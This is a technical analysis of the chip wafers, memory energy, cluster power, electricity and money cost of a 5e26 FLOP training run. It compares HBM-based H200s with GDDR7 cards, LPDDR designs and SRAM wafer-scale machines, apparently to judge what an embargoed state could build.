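**SambaNova's** SN30 kept its weights in DDR that delivered only 0.2 terabytes per second. Hu and colleagues measured at most 51 TFLOP/s, 18% of peak, and found that slow memory limited performance. SambaNova responded by adding HBM, which suggests that a moderate amount of SRAM in front of very slow DRAM isn't enough.

**Dojo** was Tesla's machine for training the models that drive its cars. Each chip had 440 megabytes of SRAM, and Tesla joined 25 chips into a tile with very fast links. The tiles had no HBM, but the cards that fed them data had 32 gigabytes of it each. The full system Tesla planned would have had 1.3 terabytes of SRAM and 13 terabytes of HBM, so Dojo isn't an example of training without HBM.

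### Advanced wafers become the constraint

To compare an SRAM machine's use of advanced silicon with a GPU's, calculate the speed a factory gets from one wafer:

speed per wafer = dies per wafer × share that can be sold × peak speed of each die

About 63 dies the size of the H200's fit on a standard wafer. If the factory can sell 80% of them, one wafer provides about 50 PFLOP/s. The WSE-3 is a whole wafer, and nearly all of them work because Cerebras includes 970,000 cores and needs only 900,000. The following table gives each chip the same 40% MFU and each ordinary die the same 80% yield:

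| Chip | Process node | Dense 16-bit speed per wafer (PFLOP/s) | Wafers for 5e26 FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-3 in a CS-3 | 5 nm | 15.6 | 9,300 |
| WSE-3 in a CS-4 | 5 nm | 31 | 4,600 |
| H200 | 4 nm | 50 | 2,900 |
| GB200 | 4 nm | 64 | 2,300 |
| Purpose-built GDDR7 chip | 4 nm | 43 | 3,400 |
| WSE-2 | 7 nm | 7.5 | 19,300 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 15 | 9,300 |

TSMC's 4 nm process is a refinement of its 5 nm process, so the first five rows are a fair comparison. The CS-3 needs about three times as many advanced wafers as the H200, and the CS-4 needs about 1.6 times as many. The 80% yield is an assumption. Xie and colleagues say that well under half of dies this large are usually free of defects, but GPU makers sell many of the rest with the faulty parts switched off. At a 50% yield, the H200s would need 4,600 wafers, the same as the CS-4.

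The purpose-built GDDR7 chip needs fewer wafers than either Cerebras system: about 3,900 at 35% MFU, the top of the range for a large GDDR cluster. A state with a limited supply of advanced wafers would therefore get more training from GDDR than from SRAM, provided it could build the network.

The gap exists mainly because SRAM cells cover half of the WSE-3. Golden and colleagues found the CS-3 about as fast per square millimetre as the H100, but that comparison again uses peak speeds for sparse computation. At dense peak speeds, the H100 is about 3.6 times as fast per square millimetre as the CS-3.

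Newer processes will probably widen the gap, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras fitted 18 gigabytes of SRAM on a wafer at 16 nm and 40 at 7 nm, but only 44 at 5 nm. SRAM cells in TSMC's common 3 nm process are no smaller than those in its 5 nm process, according to Xie and colleagues.

Suppose a new process fits twice as much logic into the same area but no more SRAM. A GPU that is nearly all logic almost doubles its speed per wafer. An SRAM machine that starts with its area split evenly between logic and SRAM has to give two thirds of the wafer to SRAM to keep the same memory per unit of speed. Its speed per wafer then rises by only a third, and its wafer penalty grows by half. Cerebras avoided the problem in the CS-4 by staying at 5 nm and using more power.

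The other option is to stack memory on the processor. Nvidia plans to bond extra SRAM on top of a future Groq chip, and Cerebras has shown a concept in which a wafer of DRAM is bonded to the processor wafer. The Cerebras design would use stacked DRAM like the DF1000's and have the same problems, on a much larger piece of silicon.

Because SRAM has shrunk slowly, using an older process also reduces memory only slightly. The 7 nm WSE-2 has 91% of the WSE-3's SRAM, though only half its speed. A state limited to 7 nm could therefore build a wafer-scale machine with nearly as much memory as the WSE-3, if it could also reproduce Cerebras's wiring between dies, power delivery and cooling. But the purpose-built 7 nm GDDR7 chip would still provide about 1.8 times as much speed per wafer.

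## Estimate memory energy, cluster power and total electricity

The megawatt figures so far cover only the chips at their rated power, without servers, network or cooling, and they don't separate out the power used by memory. HBM has short wires and a reputation for efficiency, and many people believe GDDR's longer wires would make training use far more power. The first step in testing this is to find the energy per bit, which is the energy needed to move one bit between memory and processor, measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

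### Why moving a bit takes energy

A wire holds electric charge, like a small capacitor. To send a 1 after a 0, a chip has to charge the wire to the signal voltage, and that energy turns into heat. In random data a 1 follows a 0 a quarter of the time, so on average:

energy per bit = ¼ × capacitance × voltage²

Capacitance grows with length, so doubling a wire's length roughly doubles the energy. Voltage has a larger effect because it is squared. Samsung lowered the voltage driving HBM4's vertical connections from 1.1 to 0.75 volts. The formula predicts a saving of 54%, and Digital Today reports about 50%.

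Each bit takes more energy to send at higher speeds. On a long wire, a fast signal arrives weak and mixed with its own echoes, so the sender needs a higher voltage. The receiver needs resistors to absorb the echoes and extra circuits to clean up the signal. SK Hynix's newest GDDR7 reaches 30 gigabits per second per connection at about 1 volt but needs 1.2 volts to reach 48, according to *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026).

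According to Ferro and Kamath's *GDDR Memory for High-Performance AI Inference* (2025), a designer can reach roughly 500 gigabytes per second with either 128 GDDR7 connections at 32 gigabits per second each or 384 LPDDR5X connections at 9.6 gigabits per second each. HBM3 has so many connections that each can run even more slowly.

Moving data from an HBM stack to the processor takes very little energy because the wires are short and slow. *RPU* (2026) puts it at 0.25 pJ per bit, out of a total of 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E. Most of the rest goes to moving data inside the stack, across each DRAM die and down through the layers. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 HBM2 chips and found that constantly switching one set of these internal wires raised power by 29%. GDDR and LPDDR also have to move data across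 their dies, so HBM's short external wires save less energy than one might expect.

### Energy per bit for each kind of memory

Makers' figures and measurements differ by about a factor of two, so they need separate columns:

| Memory | Makers' basis (pJ per bit) | Measured or modelled in use (pJ per bit) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM, 8-kilobyte block | – | 0.12 | Cells and nearby wires |
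| Hybrid-bonded DRAM | 1.4 to 2.3 (estimated) | – | Cells, wires on the die and the bond |
| HBM3E | 3.4 to 3.9 | 6.9 | In use: all memory power the GPU reports |
| HBM4 | 2.3 to 2.8 | 6.2 to 6.7 | Cells, internal wires and the stack's end of the interface |
| GDDR6 | 6.5 | – | Probably the memory package only |
| GDDR7 | 4.5 | – | Probably the memory package only |
| LPDDR5X | – | 8.5 | Memory packages, including standby |
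| LPDDR6 | – | 6 to 7 | LPDDR5X figure minus claimed savings |

**HBM.** Olgun and colleagues ran a program that read memory as fast as possible on three H200s. The memory drew an average of 248 watts at 4.52 terabytes per second, or 6.9 pJ per bit. TrendForce's *HBM4 Race Heats Up* (2025) reports Samsung's figure for HBM3E as 3.9 pJ per bit. The measurement includes standby and refresh power, and perhaps power for some circuits outside the stacks, while makers probably quote figures for favourable conditions.

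Estimates for HBM4 disagree in the same way. Samsung claims about 40% better efficiency than HBM3E, and Micron claims over 20%, according to I-Connect007's *Micron Ships HBM4 to Key Customers to Power Next-Gen AI Platforms*. The table applies Samsung's claim to its figure of 3.9. Olgun and colleagues modelled HBM4 from the published standard and found almost no gain at full speed, because the higher data rate cancels the benefit of the lower voltage. Their model leaves out manufacturing improvements, so the actual gain is probably between their estimate and the manufacturers' claims.

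**GDDR.** Micron gives 6.5 pJ per bit for GDDR6 and 4.5 pJ per bit for GDDR7, but doesn't state what these figures cover. By manufacturers' figures, GDDR7 uses 15% to 30% more energy per bit than HBM3E. The calculations below cautiously assume 9 pJ per bit for GDDR7, in case its energy in use is also about twice the manufacturer's figure.

**LPDDR.** Micron's *The role of low-power (LP) memory in data center workloads* reports that LPDDR5X drew 19.9 watts while moving 293 gigabytes per second, or 8.5 pJ per bit. This can't be compared fairly with HBM's 6.9 pJ per bit, because the power was estimated with an Nvidia model rather than measured, and the program mixed reads with writes. LPDDR's reputation for efficiency comes from comparison with DDR5 server memory, which took 50 pJ per bit in the same test. LPDDR6 should improve on LPDDR5X. TrendForce's *Samsung LPDDR6 Memory Specs Unveiled*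 (2025) says Samsung's version uses about a fifth less power, and Ahmad and colleagues report a 27% cut in its read power.

*The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) lists the energy of a 64-bit access to a small SRAM block on a 7 nm chip, which comes to 0.12 pJ per bit. Reading from a large cache takes more energy because the data travels farther. The same list gives 5.5 pJ per bit for HBM2 and 20 pJ per bit for DDR3 and DDR4.

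**Hybrid-bonded DRAM.** Dongfang Suanxin hasn't published an energy figure for the DF1000, so the table's range is an estimate. It takes the 3.44 pJ in *RPU* and subtracts the energy used by the link to the processor and by the vertical connections through 6 to 12 layers, at 0.148 pJ per layer. The bond itself should use very little energy. Ahmad and colleagues describe an Intel test chip in which moving data between two bonded dies took about as much energy as moving it within one.

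### From picojoules to watts

Memory power is the bandwidth in use, in bits per second, times the energy per bit. At the H200's full bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, each pJ per bit adds 38.4 watts, so at about 6.9 pJ per bit its memory draws about 265 watts. At the RTX PRO 6000's full 1.8 terabytes per second, each pJ per bit adds 14.4 watts, so at about 9 pJ per bit its memory draws about 130 watts.

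The 248 watts that Olgun and colleagues measured is 35% of the H200's 700-watt limit. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of memory's share of power during training, but it must be well below 35%, because training uses only part of the bandwidth.

The dense layer from the bandwidth estimate performs 39.6 trillion FLOP of weight multiplications. If each input and result moved to or from memory only once, the layer would move about 25 gigabytes. Calculating in tiles 2,000 numbers wide requires rereading some inputs, which raises the total to about 55 gigabytes. At 40% MFU, an H200 takes a tenth of a second to do the multiplications.

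The 10-trillion-parameter mixture of experts moves more data for the same arithmetic because each expert receives only about 285 tokens at a time. For each group of tokens, the chip has to read the expert's weights and update its gradients.

| H200 at 40% MFU | Dense layer | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes moved per 1,000 FLOP | 0.6 to 1.4 | about 5 |
| Share of full bandwidth | 5% to 12% | 40% |
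| Memory power (watts) | 14 to 30 | 105 |
| Share of the 700-watt limit | 2% to 4% | 15% |
| Energy for each pJ per bit, over 5e26 FLOP (gigawatt-hours) | 0.7 to 1.5 | 5.3 |

These figures are slightly low because memory also uses power for standby and refresh. Still, replacing HBM3E at 6.9 pJ with GDDR7 at 9 pJ would add only 1.5 to 11 gigawatt-hours, or 1% to 5%, to a run whose chips use 246 gigawatt-hours at rated power. Even memory as inefficient as DDR4, at 20 pJ, would add no more than 28%.

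Some of the systems described earlier keep the model in the server's main memory, where DDR5 uses 50 pJ per bit transferred. But a PCIe slot limits that traffic to about 56 gigabytes per second, so it draws only 23 watts per card.

Memory uses a much larger share of the power during rollouts. Golden and colleagues found that Nvidia GPUs draw only 45% to 60% of their rated power when generating text, because the processor is mostly waiting. At full bandwidth and 6.9 pJ per bit, an H100's memory would account for about half of that power.

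An RTX PRO 6000 takes 2.7 times as long as an H200 to generate the same answers when memory bandwidth is the limit. If both draw the same fraction of their rated power, it uses 2.3 times the energy. Most of the extra energy goes to keeping the rest of the chip on for longer because the memory is slow, and little of it comes from the difference in energy per bit.

### Larger causes of extra power

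The central estimate for the 5e26 run was 410,000 RTX PRO 6000s, which draw 246 megawatts at rated power, or 2.4 times the H200s' 102. Almost all of the difference comes from the processor and its utilization:

| Difference from the H200 baseline | Increase in chip energy |
|---|---|
| GDDR7 at 9 pJ per bit instead of HBM3E at 6.9 | 1% to 5% |
| RTX PRO 6000's processor: more watts for the same peak speed | 68% |
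| MFU of 28% instead of 40% | 43% |
| 7 nm chip (A100) instead of 4 nm | 81% |
| 12 nm chip (V100) instead of 4 nm | 240% |

Multiplying the second and third rows gives the factor of 2.4. The rated power used to calculate them already includes the memory's power. The lack of HBM accounts for only part of the lower MFU.

A purpose-built chip could avoid much of the 68%. If the 4 nm GDDR7 design with 830 TFLOP/s drew 700 watts and reached 35% MFU, its cluster would need about 1.4 times the baseline's chip power.

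The A100 and V100 have HBM, so their higher energy use comes from older processes and designs. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI GPUs become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and a broader set of GPUs 26%. At those rates, training on chips three years out of date takes 2.0 to 2.7 times as much energy. This penalty matters most for the DF1000. Even if its bonded memory used no energy, that would save about 15% of the chip energy in the mixture-of-experts example, far less than its 14 nm processor is likely to add.

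SRAM machines are further evidence that energy per bit has little effect on the total. Reading SRAM takes a small fraction of the energy of reading HBM, but a cluster of CS-3s at 40% MFU still needs 2.3 times the baseline's power.

### Build cluster power from its parts

Each GPU server also has host processors, which are ordinary CPUs that prepare data and manage the GPUs, along with main memory, storage, network adapters, fans and power supplies. The estimate below assumes eight chips per server and the following amounts:

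- 1,000 watts per server for host processors, main memory and storage
- 500 watts per H200 server for the switches that connect NVLink
- 25 watts per network adapter, with one for each H200 and one for every two RTX PRO 6000s
- 20% of all server components' power for fans and losses in power supplies
- 2,500 watts per network switch, including optical parts

The site also draws power for cooling and loses some in the building's electrical system. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the power of the whole site divided by the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.4 for a site at peak load.

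| Peak power (megawatts) | 146,000 H200s | 410,000 RTX PRO 6000s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 102 | 246 |
| Host processors, main memory, storage | 18 | 51 |
| NVLink switches and network adapters | 13 | 5 |
| Fans and power-supply losses | 27 | 60 |
| Network switches | 14 | 20 |
| Cooling and building | 70 | 153 |
| Total | 244 | 536 |

The graphics cards need almost three times as many servers, which adds 33 megawatts for host equipment. GDDR7's higher energy per bit would account for about 1 to 5 megawatts. The total power ratio is 2.2, slightly below the 2.4 for the chips alone, because the RTX servers have no NVLink switches and fewer adapters per card. A state that gave its GDDR servers faster links or more adapters would lose some of that power saving.

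The component figures are rough, but the H200 total, 2.4 times the power of the chips, is close to other estimates. Epoch AI used Nvidia's specifications and reference designs for the GB200 to calculate factors of 1.53 for the server and 1.14 for other computing equipment. Multiplying these by Epoch's PUE of 1.4 also gives 2.4. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* puts GPUs at 50% to 60% of a large facility's energy, which implies a lower multiple of 1.7 to 2. Part of the gap may come from averaging over a year, since cooling takes less power on average than at peak.

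There is no comparable reference figure for large GDDR clusters. Applying Epoch AI's multiple to the RTX PRO 6000s would give 600 megawatts instead of 536.

### Convert megawatts to gigawatt-hours

A cluster rarely draws its full rated power. In its estimate for Grok 4, Epoch AI assumes that average power during training is about three quarters of peak, with an average PUE of 1.2. The energy for a run is then:

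gigawatt-hours = peak computing power in megawatts × 0.75 × 1.2 × hours ÷ 1,000

Computing power here means everything in the table except cooling and building, or 174 megawatts for the H200s. One hundred days contain 2,400 hours. The range of MFU from the measured training runs gives three results for the graphics cards:

| | H200, 40% MFU | RTX PRO 6000, 35% | RTX PRO 6000, 28% | RTX PRO 6000, 20% |
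|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 146,000 | 328,000 | 410,000 | 574,000 |
| Peak power, whole site (megawatts) | 244 | 429 | 536 | 750 |
| Energy in 100 days (gigawatt-hours) | 376 | 662 | 827 | 1,158 |
| Energy ratio | 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The energy ratios may be a little high. Enskat and Wiesner found that a GPU draws less power when its MFU is lower, so cards that spend more time waiting should average less than three quarters of their rated power. If they averaged 65%, the central ratio would be 1.9. Waiting would reduce the power draw of SRAM machines less, because the CS-3 draws most of its rated power even when idle.

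Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, somewhat less than the H200 result for the same 5e26 FLOP. The estimate is based on 246 million H100-hours, which implies 565 TFLOP/s per chip, or 57% of the 16-bit peak. Few large runs reach that rate at 16 bits, so the estimate may reflect some 8-bit training. Epoch also assumes more power for servers and networking, which narrows the gap between the two results.

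An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Over the 100-day run, the H200 cluster would use as much electricity as 130,000 households, and the central RTX PRO 6000 cluster as much as 285,000. An average wind turbine generates 10 gigawatt-hours a year, by Epoch AI's figure, so the H200 cluster would need the output of about 140 turbines and the RTX PRO 6000 cluster about 300.

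### Peak power and total energy limit different things

A cluster's peak power, in megawatts, determines where it can operate, because the site needs enough transformers, cooling, and grid or generator capacity for the highest load. The electricity bill depends on the total energy used, in gigawatt-hours.

Ostrovsky notes that xAI opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days by installing gas turbines. The central GDDR cluster would need almost four sites of that size, compared with fewer than two for the H200s. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for computing power at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The graphics cards need 2.2 times the peak power of the H200s, and at that rate sites would grow by the same factor in less than a year.

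A state can reduce peak power by using fewer cards and training for longer. About 186,000 RTX PRO 6000s could complete the same run in 220 days with a peak of 244 megawatts, the same as the H200 cluster. The run would still use about 827 gigawatt-hours, because the number of cards doesn't change how much work each one does per unit of energy.

It can also divide the cluster among sites, if the model trains well with infrequent exchanges between them. The 100-day GDDR run would need at least 54 sites to keep each one below 10 megawatts, the power at which satellites reliably find data centres, compared with 25 for the H200s. Each GDDR site would hold about 7,600 cards, enough for several copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model.

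## Estimate the money cost

The price of a training run depends on whose costs it counts. There are three bases to choose from:

- **Rental** is what a cloud company charges for an hour on a chip, with everything included.
- **Purchase** is what a buyer pays for servers, including the chip designer's profit.
- **Production** is what a state pays for wafers, memory and assembly if it makes its own chips. It includes no profit for the designer, but the state has to pay for the design itself.

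Using an H200 for 100 days costs $9,600 at the market rent, about $2,800 as a share of a server's purchase price, and about $270 as a share of the chip's production cost. Both costs in a penalty ratio therefore have to be calculated on the same basis.

### The RTX 5090's 2.7-fold advantage

Luo and colleagues calculate that the RTX 5090 provides about 2.7 times as much peak computing per dollar as the H200. They divide each chip's peak speed by an hourly price, $4.00 for the H200 and $0.31 for the RTX 5090. The $4.00 is a public rental price from August 2026, but the $0.31 is their own cost of owning a card, because Nvidia's licence terms keep the RTX 5090 off most rental platforms. An eight-card server costs them about 12,000 yuan ($1,763) a month, including electricity, if they spread the hardware cost over five years.

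Comparing the cost of owning the two chips requires a price for an H200 server. *Horizon-LM*, by Yuan and colleagues, puts a full server at more than $510,000 and a single high-end accelerator at about $60,000, but doesn't name the model. Tom's Hardware reported that H100s sold for $30,000 to $40,000 each at the height of the 2023 shortage, which suggests at least $310,000 for a server. The calculations below assume $400,000 per server and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. The electricity adds about 9 cents an hour for each H200.

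| Price basis for the H200 | Cost per hour | RTX 5090's peak computing per dollar, relative to the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | $4.00 | 2.7 |
| Owned for five years, $510,000 server | $1.56 | 1.1 |
| Owned for five years, $400,000 server | $1.24 | 0.85 |
| Owned for five years, $310,000 server | $0.98 | 0.67 |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from mixing the two bases. The RTX PRO 6000, which uses GDDR, rented for $1.89 an hour on the same date. At rental prices, it provides only 8% more peak computing per dollar than the H200, which uses HBM.

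Luo and colleagues add that some private providers confirmed rents similar to the paper's $0.31. If that holds for the 5090, a customer would get 2.7 times as much computing per dollar by renting a 5090 instead of an H200. But that would be because owners charge over three times their costs for an H200 and almost nothing above cost for a 5090. A state that owns its cluster wouldn't benefit from that difference in markup.

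### What an HBM accelerator costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the best public breakdown of an HBM accelerator. The B200 is the GPU in the GB200 system, and its cost is made up as follows:

- **Memory, $2,900.** The chip has 192 gigabytes of HBM3E, at about $15 per gigabyte.
- **Packaging, $1,100.** This is the price of TSMC's CoWoS process.
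- **Packaging failures, about $1,000.** If this step fails, the dies and memory already in the package are lost. Estimates range from $420 to $1,700.
- **Processor dies, $900.** A wafer costs about $17,000, and roughly 60% of its dies work, so each of the two large dies costs about $450.
- **Board, power parts and assembly, about $500.** This is what remains of the total.

At the reported price of $30,000 to $40,000, Nvidia's gross margin is about 80%. The margin is probably lower in practice because Nvidia mostly sells complete servers and racks. The same kind of estimate for the H200 is $3,480, according to Epoch AI's methodology for its chip component data.

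According to Epoch AI, memory's 63% share of the four largest designers' component spending could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if every component's cost is at an extreme. All of these figures predate most of the recent rise in DRAM prices.

### The rise in DRAM prices

Ordinary DRAM became much more expensive within a year. Evertiq (2026) reports that contract prices rose 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025. TrendForce then forecast another 90% to 95% for the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecasts a rise of 13% to 18% for the third quarter, and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast of 10% to 15% for the fourth. Compounding the midpoints gives a 3.7-fold increase, even without the second quarter of 2026.

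Revenue figures suggest a larger increase. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites Counterpoint's finding that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew about 4%, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. With the fourth-quarter increase, the total rise is about fivefold.

This has affected GDDR and LPDDR too. StorageNewsletter explains that graphics memory competes with DDR5 for similar production capacity, so its price rose in early 2026 even though demand had softened. In July, TrendForce noted that the price of GDDR7 was still rising, although the RTX PRO 6000 had created less demand for it than expected. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that manufacturers are withdrawing from GDDR6, and that GDDR7 output is limited because they give server memory priority.

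A large buyer might not find enough memory at any listed price. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), industry sources said supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (Yicai, 2026) reports that long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all purchases. But a state under embargo probably couldn't get such a contract from the three leading makers.

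HBM has risen much less. In *MegaTrain*, Yuan and colleagues put it at about $20 per gigabyte in April 2026, and TrendForce's range for HBM4 in 2027, as EconoTimes reports it, works out at $24 to $44. The estimates below use these prices per gigabyte:

| Memory | 2025 | Late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | $15 | $25 | Epoch AI for 2025; late 2026 assumed from the figures above |
| LPDDR5X | $3.30 | $17 | Assumed equal to DDR5, which cost less than a quarter as much as HBM3E and then rose fivefold |
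| GDDR7 | $4 | $20 | Assumed to cost a fifth more than DDR5 |

The late-2026 prices could easily be wrong by a third. *MegaTrain* gives only $6 to $8 for LPDDR, which probably reflects older contracts, while TechInsights found HBM and ordinary DRAM prices nearly equal in the second quarter. HBM prices may also be rising faster than ordinary DRAM prices again. Yicai reports that average DRAM prices will rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter with HBM included, and 10% to 15% without it.

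### Pricing a chip with GDDR or LPDDR

A B200 has two large dies and 192 gigabytes of memory. Two purpose-built GDDR7 chips, each with one die and 96 gigabytes, would have the same total die area and memory, so their production costs are easy to compare with the B200's. The GDDR7 chips don't need CoWoS packaging, so the estimate allows $100 per chip for an ordinary package. It allows another $600 per chip for the board, power parts and assembly, because the board has to carry the memory and its wiring. Epoch AI's allowance for such parts ranges from about $250 to $800 per chip.

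| Production cost (dollars) | B200, 2025 | Two GDDR7 chips, 2025 | B200, late 2026 | Two GDDR7 chips, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 192 GB | 2,900 | 770 | 4,800 | 3,840 |
| Processor dies | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Packaging | 1,100 | 200 | 1,100 | 200 |
| Packaging failures | 1,000 | – | 1,500 | – |
| Board, power parts, assembly | 500 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Total | 6,400 | 3,070 | 8,800 | 6,140 |

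The two GDDR7 chips would have about 15% less peak speed than the B200. If they reached 35% MFU and the B200 reached 40%, their chip cost per useful FLOP would be 36% lower than the B200's at 2025 prices, but only 6% lower at late-2026 prices.

LPDDR is in a similar position if the designer buys no more capacity than necessary. Two chips with 128 gigabytes of LPDDR5X each would cost about $6,650. Giving each chip the full 512 gigabytes that fits around the die would raise the total to $19,700, whereas the same pair would cost about $5,700 at 2025 prices. At current prices, LPDDR has lost most of its main advantage, which was cheap capacity.

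A state with its own DRAM industry could pay less than this by ordering a domestic maker to supply GDDR at cost. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, so prices must be far above production costs. Buying at cost might bring the total back near the 2025 column, but the maker would lose the income from selling that memory at the market price.

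Low yields would raise the cost of a chip only modestly. If only 20% of the dies worked instead of 60%, a die would cost $1,350 instead of $450, and the late-2026 cost of one GDDR7 chip would rise from about $3,070 to $3,970. The state would need three times as many wafers, though, and it may not be able to make them.

Design could cost far more than production. Nvidia's chief executive said the company spent over $10 billion on its recent GPU architectures and designs, according to Tom's Hardware. A simpler chip built only for training should cost much less to design, but even a $1 billion design cost would add $5,000 per chip if spread over 200,000 chips.

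### Cost per useful FLOP on each basis

The table below gives the cost of 1e21 useful FLOP, which takes an H200 about 29 days at 40% MFU. The purchase column spreads the server's price over five years and includes electricity. The RTX PRO 6000 figure in that column assumes a $150,000 server, with $12,000 for each card and $54,000 for everything else. The production column covers only the chip and its memory, at late-2026 prices.

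| Chip | MFU | Rental | Purchase | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 40% | $2,810 | $870 | $79 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 28% | $3,720 | $990 | $140 |
| RTX 5090 | 24% | – | $1,710 | $230 |
| Purpose-built 4 nm GDDR7 chip | 35% | – | – | $68 |

Compared with the H200, the RTX PRO 6000 costs 1.3 times as much per useful FLOP to rent, 1.1 times as much to buy and 1.8 times as much to make. The gap is smaller for buying than for making because Nvidia charges a much higher markup on HBM accelerators. With the server prices assumed here, an H200 sells for about $42,000, almost nine times its production cost, while an RTX PRO 6000 sells for about four times its production cost. Buyers of graphics cards and workstations wouldn't pay the markup that AI companies pay. An embargoed buyer can benefit from the lower markup, but a state that makes its own chips bears the production cost instead, so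 it would have little reason to copy a graphics card.

The RTX 5090 is the worst choice in every column that gives a price for it. Puro-2B still had a low cost on this card because the model was small enough to reach a much higher MFU than the 24% used here. That 24% is the middle of the range expected for the card in a frontier cluster.

### Servers, networks and buildings

Chip prices omit most of a data centre. Epoch AI lists what its component costs leave out, including network equipment, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, buildings and land. The following amounts are rough assumptions for a large buyer in late 2026:

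- **The rest of each server:** $64,000 with fast links between the chips and $54,000 without. About $25,000 of this is for 1.5 terabytes of main memory.
- **Network:** $6,000 per adapter, including its share of switches, cables and optical parts.
- **Buildings, cooling and power supply:** $12 million per megawatt of computing power. This includes transformers and backup power but not power stations, whose cost is part of the electricity price.

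The table applies them to four clusters that could each finish the 5e26 run in 100 days. The first two use chips bought from Nvidia. The other two belong to a state that can make 4 nm chips at production cost, with one cluster using copies of the H200 and the other using the GDDR7 design.

| Cost of the cluster (billion dollars) | 146,000 H200s, bought | 410,000 RTX PRO 6000s, bought | 146,000 H200 copies, made | 199,000 GDDR7 chips, made |
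|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with their memory | 6.1 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Rest of the servers | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Network | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Buildings, cooling, power supply | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Total | 10.3 | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.2 |

The graphics cards cost $1.2 billion less than the H200s, but the whole cluster costs $3.2 billion more because every row below the first grows with the number of chips or with their power. Each $12,000 card needs about $11,000 of building and power supply. The purpose-built GDDR7 chips also cost 14% less in total than the H200 copies, but their cluster costs 29% more.

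The rise in DRAM prices also affects the larger cluster more. The 410,000 RTX PRO 6000s carry 39 petabytes of GDDR7, compared with 21 petabytes of HBM on the H200s. Their servers hold 77 petabytes of main memory, compared with 27 in the H200 servers. At the assumed prices, the rise since 2025 has added about $1.7 billion to the cost of memory for the RTX PRO 6000s and $0.6 billion for the H200s. Putting less main memory in each server would save some of this money but leave less room there for the model state. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

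Chip design, training software and most research staff cost about the same for 150,000 chips as for 400,000, so including them would raise the total cost but lower the penalty ratio.

### Charge one run with its share

A cluster can do other work after the run, so the run should pay for only part of it. The standard way to calculate that part is straight-line amortization:

run's share = purchase price × length of run ÷ (service life × fraction of life in use)

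Suppose chips, servers and network last five years, buildings last fifteen, and the owner uses everything 80% of the time. A 100-day run then accounts for 6.8% of the cost of the equipment (100 ÷ 1,460 days) and 2.3% of the cost of the buildings. The run's cost also includes all the electricity it uses.

| Cost of the run (million dollars) | H200s, bought | RTX PRO 6000s, bought | H200 copies, made | GDDR7 chips, made |
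|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | 560 | 611 | 189 | 233 |
| Buildings, cooling, power supply | 48 | 105 | 48 | 65 |
| Electricity | 30 | 66 | 30 | 41 |
| Total | 638 | 782 | 267 | 339 |

The penalty ratio for money is 1.2 between the two bought clusters and 1.3 between the two the state makes itself. Renting 146,000 H200s for 100 days would cost $1.4 billion and renting 410,000 RTX PRO 6000s $1.9 billion, a ratio of 1.3. Electricity is only 5% to 12% of the total cost when the cluster is owned, so doubling its price would hardly change the ratios.

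The simple formula ignores interest. With an interest rate *i* and a service life of *L* years, the yearly cost of equipment becomes:

yearly cost = purchase price × *i* ÷ (1 − (1 + *i*)^−*L*)

At 10% interest, this adds about a third to the cost of the equipment and nearly doubles the cost of the buildings. The run then costs $860 million on one bought cluster and $1.08 billion on the other, and the ratio of the two costs rises only from 1.23 to 1.25.

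The assumed service life matters more, because a state that built a cluster for one run and then had no use for it would have to charge the full $10.3 billion or $13.5 billion to that run. A longer run reduces the upfront cost but has almost no effect on the amortized cost. A 220-day run would use a cluster of 186,000 RTX PRO 6000s costing about $6.1 billion instead of $13.5 billion, but the run's share would remain about $780 million.

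## A worked estimate for one frontier run on four kinds of hardware

A cluster that performs 5e26 FLOP in 100 days has to do 57.9 million TFLOP/s of useful work (5e26 FLOP ÷ 8.64 million seconds). The number of chips follows from the peak speed and MFU of each:

chips = 57.9 million ÷ (peak in TFLOP/s × MFU)

The baseline is the H200, which is a generation old but still typical of large clusters. According to the think tank IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the H200's generation, Hopper. The RTX PRO 6000 represents hardware with GDDR7 memory, and the Cerebras CS-3 represents hardware with SRAM.

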